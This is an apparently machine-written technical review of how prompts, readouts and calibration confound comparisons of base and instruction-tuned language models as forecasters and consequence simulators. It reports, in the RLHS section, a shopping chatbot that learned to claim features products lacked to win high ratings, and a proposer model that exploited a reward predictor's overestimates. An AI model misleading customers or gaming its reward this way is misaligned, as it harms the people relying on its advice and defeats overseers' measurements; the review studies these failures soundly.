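# Confounds in comparing base and instruction-tuned language models as predictors of outcomes

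## Base models, instruction-tuned models and the prediction of outcomes

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages, first producing a base model and then an instruction-tuned model. Researchers can use either model to predict how an experiment will turn out, what a person will choose, or what will happen to someone who follows a piece of advice. Several groups have compared the two, and on some tasks the base model scores higher. These results are hard to interpret. The two models respond to different prompts and give their answers in different ways, so a gap in scores may come from how the researcher obtained the forecast.

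### How a base model becomes an assistant

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole collection. That sum is small when the model gives high probability to what people wrote, whether or not it is true. A *base model* is a language model that has had only this training.

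Software generates text with a base model by drawing a token from the predicted probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and repeating. The model therefore continues whatever text it receives. If the input is a question, the output continues the kind of document in which that question tends to appear, so it may be an answer, as on a trivia page, or another question, as on an exam paper.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-training" for everything that adapts a base model to a narrower purpose, including training for step-by-step reasoning and for images. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow users' requests. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and please raters; some papers call it "aligned", "chat" or "post-trained".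 A *matched pair* is a base model and the instruction-tuned model that the same developer made from it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard recipe in an appendix to *RLHS*, a paper on training chatbots to give better advice. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues next-token training on demonstrations, each a request followed by a good reply. After enough demonstrations, the model's most likely continuation of a request is a reply. Preference training comes next. Raters compare two replies to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to assign each reply a number r such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write replies with high r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model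 as it was before this step. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, has the same aim but trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

The probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form. For a request x and a reply y, with p₀ the model before preference training and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

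p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Preference training, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's appeal to raters. Suppose the two possible replies are that a new shop will prosper and that it will close, and the starting model gives each a probability of one half. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If raters prefer the cheerful reply by a margin equal to β, its odds rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability rises to 73%, although the model has learned nothing new about shops. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and raters may well reward accuracy where they can check it, so the formula shows how a bias could arise but not how large it would be.

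Instruction tuning also changes the form of the input. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations formatted with a *chat template*, a set of special tokens that mark where the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. A model's *native format* is the one its developer trained it on, which is plain text for a base model and the chat template for an instruction-tuned one. The template's tokens may not have appeared in a base model's training data, and an instruction-tuned model given plain text lacks the tokens that normally precede its replies.

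### Three things to predict

An *outcome predictor* is a model that a researcher asks to predict an event and then scores against the actual result. Work from the last two years covers three kinds of target.

One kind of outcome a model can predict is the result of an experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model the description of a proposed change to a training recipe and ask how much the change will lower the trained model's error on held-out text. The correct answer comes from running the training. *MLE-World* (2026) similarly has a model read the code of a machine-learning program and predict what the terminal will print.

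Another prediction target is human choice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well a model's probabilities match 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. It distinguishes this from the more common practice of letting a model play the game. A model that played the theoretically best strategy would predict people badly, because people depart from that strategy in regular ways.

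The third target is the consequence of advice, meaning what happens after someone asks what to do and acts on the answer. This is the hardest of the three to score. A laboratory can run the experiment, and a dataset records the choice, but the person who receives advice has usually not acted on it yet, and nobody observes what would have followed from different advice. A *consequence simulator* is an outcome predictor used to fill this gap by playing out what follows from an action or a piece of advice.

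### Feedback in hindsight

Liang and colleagues built a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), around such a simulator. When a customer rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation, the television they chose has not arrived yet, so the rating reflects how they expect the purchase to turn out. The chatbot can therefore improve its rating by raising the customer's expectations without helping them make a better purchase. RLHS delays the rating until after the outcome has been simulated. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a second model simulates the outcome, for example whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer then says which of two chatbots served them better, and the researchers use those preferences to train the chatbot.

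In the main experiments, the chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the world. Each customer had one absolute requirement and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. After Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, average customer satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average benefit was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and benefit rose to 0.18. In a study with 200 human participants, using Llama-3-8B, 64% of buyers regretted their purchase after advice from the chatbot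 trained on immediate ratings, compared with 23% after advice from the one trained with simulated hindsight.

Liang and colleagues concede that the simulator will make mistakes, but argue that it can be trusted because those mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, provided the conversation stays out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot then has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. Liang and colleagues also tested a weaker simulator, replacing the large model with the chatbot's own small model, and the average benefit was still positive at 0.12.

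This holds for the chatbot's wording, but less well for the action that the wording leads to, which the simulator needs as input. Suppose a chatbot has no information on whether a cheap television has 8K resolution, and the true chance is 40%. If the set would be the cheapest suitable one when it qualifies, then on the scale above buying it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest "the listing doesn't specify" that leads the customer to buy nothing is therefore the better advice. But if the simulator overestimates the chance at 65%, buying appears to be worth 0.3, and training favors whatever wording leads to the purchase. Raising every product's estimated value by the same amount would not change how two purchases rank, but it would still favor buying over not buying. If every simulated story ends well, hindsight adds no information, and the method moves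 back toward the immediate ratings it was meant to replace.

The shopping experiments barely test this weakness, because the outcome there is a plain fact about a product. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios. Its choices matched theirs 95% of the time, and its preferences between chatbots matched the majority's every time. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product really met the requirement, so a simulator's optimism could not affect that stage either. With advice about a career or a quarrel, the simulator would have to make up far more of the outcome.

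Lin and colleagues found that optimizing against a simulator can exploit its mistakes. They trained one model to propose changes to training recipes and used another, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, to predict the gain from each proposal, which served as the reward. The predictor worked from 100 records of real experiments. At training step 16, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected by chance. The proposer had drifted toward ideas that the predictor overrated. One change to an optimizer had a predicted gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 in normalized units but a real one of −1.46, and its share of the relevant proposals rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. When the researchers periodically ran the highest-rated proposals and added the real results to the records, accuracy at step 128 was 61%. The parallel with advice is imperfect,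 since this predictor reads the proposal itself, whereas the simulator in RLHS need not see the conversation. Still, the proposer found the predictor's overestimates without being given a motive to deceive, because training rewarded high predicted gains.

### Simulators in use

Researchers now routinely use language models to predict the outcomes of actions. In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts in an environment, by running commands or clicking through a website. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a language world model as one that takes a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and predicts the next observation. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained such models on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including search engines, terminals and Android phones,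 and then trained agents inside the simulations. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2026) use a simulator while the agent is working. The simulator predicts several steps ahead along different branches, and the agent takes the action whose predicted future has the highest value. In the theoretical bound that motivates their design, the simulator's single-step error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the future relative to the present, so the multiplier is 400 at γ = 0.95.

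Papers disagree about how accurate a simulator has to be. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which uses one small model to simulate both the tools and the user, holds that reasonable and consistent feedback is enough. *EnvSimBench* (2026) objects that the approach assumes the simulator is faithful, and that this assumption has had surprisingly little scrutiny.

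In studies that have checked, models often err toward pleasant outcomes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), Ni, Liu and colleagues had models predict the next position in the board game Diplomacy and price movements on the betting market Polymarket. The models overestimated how often plans succeed.

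Instruction tuning may not explain all of this optimism. In the Diplomacy result, GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly in 40.5% of cases when it saw every player's orders, but in only 7.5% when it saw one player's. A predictor that cannot anticipate the opponents will overrate a plan they would have spoiled, even if it has no bias toward good news. To attribute the optimism to tuning, one has to replace the simulator with a base model and check whether the optimism disappears.

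### The suspected bias

The hypothesis behind that comparison is that instruction tuning makes a simulator predict what people approve of rather than what happens. Shapira and colleagues state it most clearly for human choices. Raters favor replies that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, while people in real bargaining bluff and retaliate, so a model trained on raters' preferences may predict the behavior people endorse rather than how they actually behave. They call this a normative bias, and their results support it for games with a history of play but show the opposite pattern for one-shot games and lotteries.

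The idea could extend to the consequences of advice in two ways. First, consequences often depend on other people. Whether confronting a landlord goes well depends on the landlord, so a model that predicts reasonable landlords will also predict that the confrontation goes well. Second, and more directly, raters may like encouraging replies, in which case the factor exp(r/β) raises the probability of good news because it is good news. The false product claims in the RLHS experiments come from this kind of pressure, though there a chatbot was addressing a customer. Whether the same pressure affects a model's description of a third person's future is an open question.

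The bias may differ between models, and it need not be toward optimism. Raters also reward caution, so a model that has learned to warn might predict too much trouble. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama most strongly toward allowing the personal preference and Qwen mildly so, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the norm. These are judgments about what is proper rather than forecasts, but they suggest that tuning does not have a single effect that one matched pair could reveal.

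### What the usual comparison changes

*Elicitation* is everything a researcher does to get a prediction out of fixed weights: the wording of the prompt, any solved examples in it, the chat template, and the readout, which is the rule that turns the model's output into a prediction. Write S(m, e) for the score of a model with weights m under elicitation e. The usual comparison reports

S(tuned, chat template) − S(base, plain text),

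and this changes m and e together.

That number may be the right one for someone choosing which system to run, since each model would run in its native format anyway. But it cannot by itself support the claim that tuning distorted what the weights contain. Using the same e for both models is the obvious remedy, but no choice of e is neutral, because the chat template is foreign to the base model and plain text is no longer the usual input for the tuned one.

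A hypothetical example shows how much e alone can change a study's conclusion. A researcher wants to know what happens to people who leave a salaried job to open a bakery because a chatbot recommended it. The researcher gives the base model a sentence about a woman named Maria who did so, then asks whether her bakery was still open a year later. The base model continues with more questions, asking how much Maria had saved and what the reader would have told her. This is a plausible continuation because similar passages appear in reading exercises, which list several questions together. The researcher finds no forecast in it, counts a failure and concludes that the base model lacks knowledge about small businesses.

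Next the researcher drops the question and opens with "Maria, 43, quit her job last spring because a chatbot told her to." This reads like the start of a newspaper feature, and the base model continues it with debts, a closed shop and regret. If 20% of such bakeries close within the year, and newspapers are ten times as likely to write about one that closed as about one that survived, then 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.8), or 71%, of the bakeries in newspapers have closed. A base model that predicts newspaper text perfectly will therefore close Maria's bakery in about 71% of its stories, although the correct forecast is 20%. The base model looked ignorant in the first trial and looks realistic in this one, beside the instruction-tuned model's encouraging paragraph, only because the prompt changed. Its weights are the same, and neither prompt elicited an estimate of how often bakeries fail.

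Shapira and colleagues normally ended their prompts with the opening of a structured data field, so that the next token had to be the decision. When they used natural language or a simplified layout instead, the base models put so little probability on the words for the possible decisions that these prompts did not yield enough data to evaluate.

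## Three ways to read a prediction out of a model

When the next token has to be the decision, as in the prompts of Shapira and colleagues, researchers can use that token's probability as the forecast. Two other common methods are to compare the probabilities the model assigns to two complete texts and to take the answer the model writes. Any of the three methods can misrepresent what the weights contain, and the error may be larger for one model in a matched base and instruction-tuned pair than for the other.

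### Option probabilities

Let x be the prompt and o₁ to oₖ the allowed answers. The researcher looks up the probability of each answer as the next token and rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one:

pᵢ = P(oᵢ | x) / Σⱼ P(oⱼ | x).

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. The prompt asks whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. If the model gives the token A a probability of 0.01 and the token B a probability of 0.03, the forecast is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. This forecast doesn't show that the other 96% of the probability lies on tokens that are neither A nor B. A model with 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B would get the same forecast.

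Models can also favor a letter because of its place in the list. Plečko and colleagues therefore repeat each question with the answers in every possible order, or in 120 random orders if there are more than 120, and average the results. For example, if a model gives A 80% whichever of two answers it stands for, each answer averages 50%. This removes the bias, but if the model responds only to the letters, the averaged forecast contains no information about the question.

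### The likelihood of a text

When the outcome is a sentence or a paragraph, the researcher can score the whole text. For a text y with T tokens, the score is the sum

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Dividing log P(y | x) by T, the number of tokens in y, gives the mean log probability per token. Perplexity, exp(−log P(y | x) / T), contains the same information and is lower for more predictable text. BrainBench tests whether models can tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results, and it treats the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

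Summing token log probabilities favors shorter texts. "The shop closed" and "The shop closed after the landlord doubled the rent" describe the same outcome, but if the longer version has six more tokens with a probability of one quarter each, its total probability is 4,096 times lower. The per-token mean removes this penalty but has a smaller problem, which is that padding a text with predictable words improves its score. Word frequency also affects scores. A sentence with "insolvent" may score lower than one with "busy" because "insolvent" is a rarer word, regardless of the shop's prospects.

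The most awkward problem is that one outcome has many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and that no single one of these probabilities is the model's confidence in Paris. The quantity of interest is the sum over all texts z with the same meaning k:

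P(k | x) = Σ P(z | x), over every z that means k.

Splitting an outcome's probability across several wordings can reverse a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Suppose a base model gives "it closed" a probability of 0.10, "it went out of business" 0.08, "it shut its doors" 0.07 and "it survived" 0.15. A researcher who compares only "it closed" with "it survived" concludes that the model predicts survival. If tuning moves all the probability of closure onto "it closed", that wording rises to 0.25, and the same comparison suggests that the tuned model predicts closure. Yet both models give closure 0.25 and survival 0.15, so only the wording has changed, not the forecast.

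### Written answers

Researchers use written answers in two ways. They can sample many answers to the same prompt and count how many predict the event. This is slow and noisy; with 50 answers and a true share of one half, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. They can also ask the model for a probability and copy the number from its reply. This requires one reply per question and works for commercial models whose developers keep token probabilities private.

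Its weakness is that the forecast depends on skills other than forecasting. The model has to interpret the question, convert whatever its weights encode into a number, and write that number where software can find it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompts that ask for a judgment about language with direct measurements of the probabilities. The prompted judgments were generally worse, and they became less consistent with the direct measurements as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

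### One matched pair, two verdicts

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, applied several readouts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. They used two sets of paired sentences, about 2,000 in all. One sentence in each pair describes a plausible event and the other a less plausible or impossible one, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". In the hardest set, both sentences contain the same words, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", so differences in length or word frequency cannot explain the result. Human ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 95% of those pairs.

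Mistral's accuracy on the hardest set was as follows.

| Readout | Base | Instruction-tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of each sentence | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Prompt: which of two numbered sentences is more plausible? | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Prompt: definition of plausibility, then yes or no for one sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt: rate one sentence from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
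| Prompt: is this sentence plausible, yes or no? | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

By log probability the base model leads by 9 points, and by the first prompt the tuned model leads by 21. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so neither gap is likely to be noise. A researcher with only the first row would conclude that tuning damaged the model's knowledge of everyday events, and one with only the second row would conclude that tuning improved it. If each model gets its best readout, the scores are 0.82 and 0.84, which is no clear difference at all. (Choosing the best readout after seeing the scores flatters both models a little.)

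Chance is 25% for the last prompt in the table, because the model has to answer yes to the plausible sentence and no to the other, and random answers get both right a quarter of the time. A model that always answers yes scores zero. The base model's 0.14 therefore suggests that it strongly prefers one of the two words, and is weak evidence about whether it knows which sentence is plausible. For the ratings, Kauf and colleagues put chance at 50%, but they count a pair as correct only if the plausible sentence gets the higher rating. A model that picked ratings at random would tie on one pair in seven and score 43%, so the base model's 0.46 is about what random guessing would produce.

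The base and tuned versions of Falcon and MPT all performed at chance on every prompt. On the same hard set, accuracy from log probabilities was 0.79 for base Falcon, 0.74 for tuned Falcon and 0.71 for both versions of MPT. On the two easier sets, log-probability accuracy differed by no more than 3 points between the base and tuned versions of any model. So tuning left most of this knowledge in place, but the prompts did not elicit it from either version of Falcon or MPT.

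Likelihood results also depend on which words the researcher scores. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used 100 short scenarios with sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense only if an earlier sentence explains that she dressed up as a canary. They checked whether the explanation raised the probability more than an irrelevant sentence about a cute child did. When they scored only the word "beak", base Mistral passed 97% of the time and tuned Mistral 90%. When they scored the whole sentence, the figures were 79% and 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a tail becomes likely whatever came before, so scoring the extra words makes the explanation's effect harder to detect. With so few scenarios, the change in which version passed more often could be chance, and so could tuned Mistral's drop of 6 points. But base Mistral fell by 18 points,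 and both versions of Falcon and MPT fell by between 15 and 23. This is a reason to score only the words that state the outcome when a forecast is written as a paragraph.

These were small, early models, and judging whether an event is plausible is easier than predicting how a particular case will end. Researchers have since found a task on which stated answers beat token probabilities for tuned models.

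### Asking for the whole distribution

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, have models predict how a group of people divided over the answers to multiple-choice questions. Let P be the observed division, Q the prediction and U an equal split. The score is

100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, an equal split scores 0, and a prediction worse than an equal split scores below 0. (In practice the benchmark uses the average of the denominator over each dataset, because the formula breaks down when people divide equally.)

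Before running the main comparison, Hu and colleagues tested stated percentages and token probabilities as readouts on several instruction-tuned models. Stated percentages scored higher for every model, and predictions from token probabilities often scored far below zero. The base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. The benchmark therefore uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones.

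The model gets a different task in each case, which probably explains much of this. For token probabilities, it is given a description of a group of people and told to answer with one option only. For stated percentages, it is told to estimate what share of the group would choose each option. Suppose people split 60 to 40. A tuned model whose training rewarded settling on one good answer may put 97% on the first option, which scores 100 · (1 − 0.37 / 0.10) = −270. When asked for the shares, the same model might write 65 and 35, which scores 50. The first score is low because token probabilities measured how firmly the model settles on one answer, even though its estimate of the split was fairly accurate.

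A study that reads token probabilities from both models can therefore underestimate how well the tuned one predicts. This may have affected Shapira and colleagues' finding that base models did better on games with a history of play, because they used decision-token probabilities throughout. But they also found that tuned models did better on one-shot games and lotteries, and a constant handicap would not produce that reversal. A varying handicap might, if people agree more in the one-shot games, because a concentrated forecast does well when people's choices are also concentrated.

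One check is to add a score that depends only on how the forecasts rank the cases. If tuning cubes the odds of every forecast, 60% becomes 77% and 70% becomes 93%, but the second case still ranks above the first. If a tuned model scores worse than its base model on the distance between forecasts and outcomes but equally well on ranking, it has probably become too confident without losing information.

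Like the usual comparison, the mixed design of Hu and colleagues changes both the weights and the readout, and the base models never had to state percentages. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the readout, a researcher would need both readouts from both models.

### When tuned models match or beat base models

Results on the benchmark by Plečko and colleagues favor tuning. The benchmark tests whether models can accurately estimate how common something is in a given group, using ten sources of US statistics on matters such as income, diabetes, drug use and arrests. On 94 tasks that define the group by two to five attributes, such as age and education, the instruction-tuned model equaled or beat its base model in all five families for which both exist. In the main text, Plečko and colleagues are more cautious and report no substantial change overall, with gains in some cases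 and losses in others.

The readout used in the comparison is not stated, but the benchmark has two, and for open-weight models both use the probabilities the model assigns to answer letters. The first is the option-probability method from the marijuana example. The second prompts the model for the probability itself, as a percentage, and offers 22 lettered answers, from 0% through five-point ranges to 100%. The model never writes a percentage, because the software picks the letter with the highest probability and uses the midpoint of its range, without averaging over different answer orders.

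Either method could make the tuned models score higher even if they knew no more than the base models. With the first, a base model that responds to the position of the letters averages 50% for yes and 50% for no, and scores zero. With the second, a base model that always favors A predicts 0% for everyone. On a number of tasks, tuning raised the score from zero to a positive number, which fits this explanation but would fit equally well if the tuned models knew more.

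The scoring rule is another reason for doubt. It sets negative scores to zero, so a wildly overconfident tuned model scores no worse than its base model on a task where the base model scores zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, a forecast scores zero if it is no more accurate than the better of two uninformed guesses, which are 50% for everyone and the more common answer for everyone. If 15% of a group have used a drug, predicting 0% is off by 15 points. A base model that predicts 31% is off by 16 and scores zero, while a tuned model that exaggerates the same lean toward "no" and predicts 3% is off by 12 and scores 20. The tuned model's forecast is more accurate, but it required no extra knowledge of drug use.

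The readout makes a large difference on this benchmark. In the main results, which cover tuned models, for groups defined by a single attribute, the best average score was 22 out of 100 with option probabilities and 41 with the lettered percentages. For groups defined by two to five attributes, the scores were 17 and 33. All of these scores are poor. On 63 of the harder tasks, a constant forecast equal to the national average would score 46, higher than any model tested. The finding on tuning shows that it did not hurt when models had to answer a lettered question under this scoring rule, but gives little reason to think that the tuned weights contain better statistics.

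### Calibration before and after tuning

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Zero is perfect.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this for six matched pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the template. They also used four readouts: the probabilities of the option letters, the probability of the token "true" when the model is asked whether a given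 answer is correct, a stated percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". These are the calibration errors, averaged over the six pairs:

| Readout | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

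The base model was better calibrated in all six pairs under all four readouts, though the size of the gap varied with the readout. This agreement makes the result much firmer than one from a single readout. Most of the loss of calibration appeared before the template was added. But a study that measured accuracy instead would favor the tuned models, which averaged 72% on the same questions without the template and 73% with it, compared with 68% for the base models.

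The two groups asked for percentages in different ways, which may explain why the high errors for stated percentages seem to contradict Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues requested all the percentages in one reply and required them to sum to 100. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options separately and asked how likely it was to be correct. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always replied "90%" would have an error of 0.65 (0.90 minus 0.25), close to the tuned models' 0.61. The tuned models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the readout. A researcher forecasting a yes-or-no outcome can check for this by asking in separate prompts how likely the shop is to survive and how likely it is to close, then seeing whether the replies add up to 100%.

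Tuned models also stated more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, the average stated percentage fell by 18 points and confidence on the verbal scale fell by 27. Calibration improved, sometimes to the level of the base model or beyond. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with an 11-point difference in stated percentages. If a tuned simulator writes a story and then rates the chance that events will go that way, the rating may be higher partly because the model wrote the story.

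Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence from repeated answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, with five solved examples in the prompt, and grouped the answers by meaning so that different wordings of the same answer counted together. Where simple text matching was not enough, they used another language model to do the grouping. The model's confidence was the largest group's share of the answers. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, but many tuned models were overconfident. A Mistral base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimization, which suggests that the change happens at that last stage.

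Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by shifting some probability to other answers. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss, but preference training replaces it with a reward that does not penalize misplaced confidence. The argument is partly proof and partly conjecture, but it predicts a further failure that the experiments confirmed. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions, because they could not predict which answer the reasoning would lead to. A consequence simulator that writes several paragraphs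 before reaching the outcome may have the same problem, although the study did not test stories.

The damage depends on the training recipe and is not inevitable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a plain right-or-wrong reward worsens calibration, and proposes an extra reward when correct answers agree with one another and incorrect ones disagree. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found underconfidence as well as overconfidence, whether they used likelihoods, stated confidence or generated answers.

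All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, and it only partly applies to forecasts. Pretraining calibrates a model to its text, so the base model in the bakery example makes predictions about bakeries that are far too pessimistic, even though it is perfectly calibrated to newspaper text.

Overconfidence can also look like optimism. A forecaster's signed bias is its mean predicted probability of a good outcome minus the observed frequency of good outcomes, so a positive value means optimism. Suppose tuning only cubes the odds, as in the earlier example. If 80% of shops survive their first year and the base model predicts 80%, the tuned model predicts 98%, a signed bias of +18 points. If the base model correctly gives a new shop a 20% chance of becoming a national chain by its tenth year, the tuned model predicts 2%, a signed bias of −18 points. The same model would therefore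 look optimistic on a test set made up mostly of ventures that succeed and pessimistic on one made up mostly of failures. A real optimistic bias would raise the forecast in both cases, so a test of optimism needs to include both likely and unlikely good outcomes.

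## Answers that miss the format

All of these readouts need output that the scoring software can use, and base models often don't produce it. How the researcher handles these failures can determine which model in a matched pair scores better.

### What the model writes instead

In an invented example, a buyer offers $40 for a bicycle listed at $60, and the prompt calls for a one-word answer on whether the seller accepts or rejects. The tuned model writes "Reject" and then the token that ends its turn, so the software stops there.

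A base model hasn't been trained to end its turn, so the software may keep generating tokens until it reaches a length limit. One likely continuation only adds more questions, as in the bakery example. Another answers the question and then continues with a new one: "Reject. A buyer offers $55 for the same bicycle. Does the seller accept or reject? Accept." Software that takes the first allowed word records "reject", while software that takes the last records "accept", which answers a question the model made up. A third continuation, "The seller thinks it over and asks for $50", is a sensible prediction but contains neither allowed word.

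Solved examples in the prompt prevent many of these failures. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in list form, gives base models such examples because a wrong answer without them could reflect either missing knowledge or a misunderstood format.

Tuned models miss formats too. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) counts a reply to a multiple-choice question as correct only if it is exactly the right option's symbol. On MMLU's four-option questions, two tuned Phi-3 models scored 0.03% and 0.00%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so these figures can't be measuring what the models know. Solved examples in the prompt can even cause the problem. A tuned model may open with "Sure, here's the answer" where the examples show only the answer. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports this problem and tests tuned models without examples.

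### Decision-token mass

With option probabilities, rescaling hides the failure, as in the marijuana example. The quantity to check is the *decision-token mass*, the share of next-token probability that falls on the allowed answers:

M(x) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | x).

In another invented example, a base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.04 and "reject" 0.01. Renormalising gives a 0.04 / 0.05 = 80% chance of acceptance, but M is only 5%. The other 95% is on tokens such as "The", "She" or a line break, which could begin a sentence that ends in either decision. Without following those sentences to their end, the researcher knows only that the model's probability of acceptance is between 4% and 99%.

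Renormalising assumes that the unread 95% of the probability splits between acceptance and refusal in the same proportion as the 5% that was read. That assumption fails if sellers accept by simply saying so but usually refuse by naming another price. If 60% of the probability is on counteroffers, the chance of acceptance cannot exceed 39%, so the reported 80% is at least twice as high as it should be.

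The last few characters of a prompt can change M greatly. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a structured field in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange labelled data, and base models put about 90% of their probability on the decision tokens. When the researchers replaced the field with "Answer:" or a still barer ending, the figure fell below 10%. Ending with "The decision is:" gave a slightly higher figure than these replacements.

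A forecast can be informative even when its mass is low. In the bargaining games, the base version of OLMo-7B had a mass of 0.00 after rounding, yet its renormalised forecasts had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. The tuned version had a mass of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.08. A positive correlation only requires the forecasts to be generally higher where people accepted, and the tiny probability on the decision tokens was enough for that. But in the other three families of games, the same base model's correlations were all close to zero, so forecasts based on so little mass need checking against outcomes before anyone relies on them.

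### Which pairs survive a filter

Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models from a family of games if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the decision tokens. They also dropped a pair if both models' forecasts had a correlation below 0.3 with people's decisions. Before these exclusions, there were 480 comparisons, with 120 pairs in each of four families.

| Filters applied | Comparisons left | Base model wins | Tuned model wins | Base share |
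|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 380 | 100 | 79% |
| Mass | 334 | 284 | 50 | 85% |
| Mass and correlation | 235 | 213 | 22 | 91% |

Base models won the majority of pairs under every combination of filter thresholds that left any to compare. The appendix reports p < 0.05 for all of these results, but its tables contain exceptions, such as 40 wins to 28 in the persuasion games (p = 0.09). The filters do affect the size of the lead, which is 9.7 to 1 in the headline result and 3.8 to 1 without filters.

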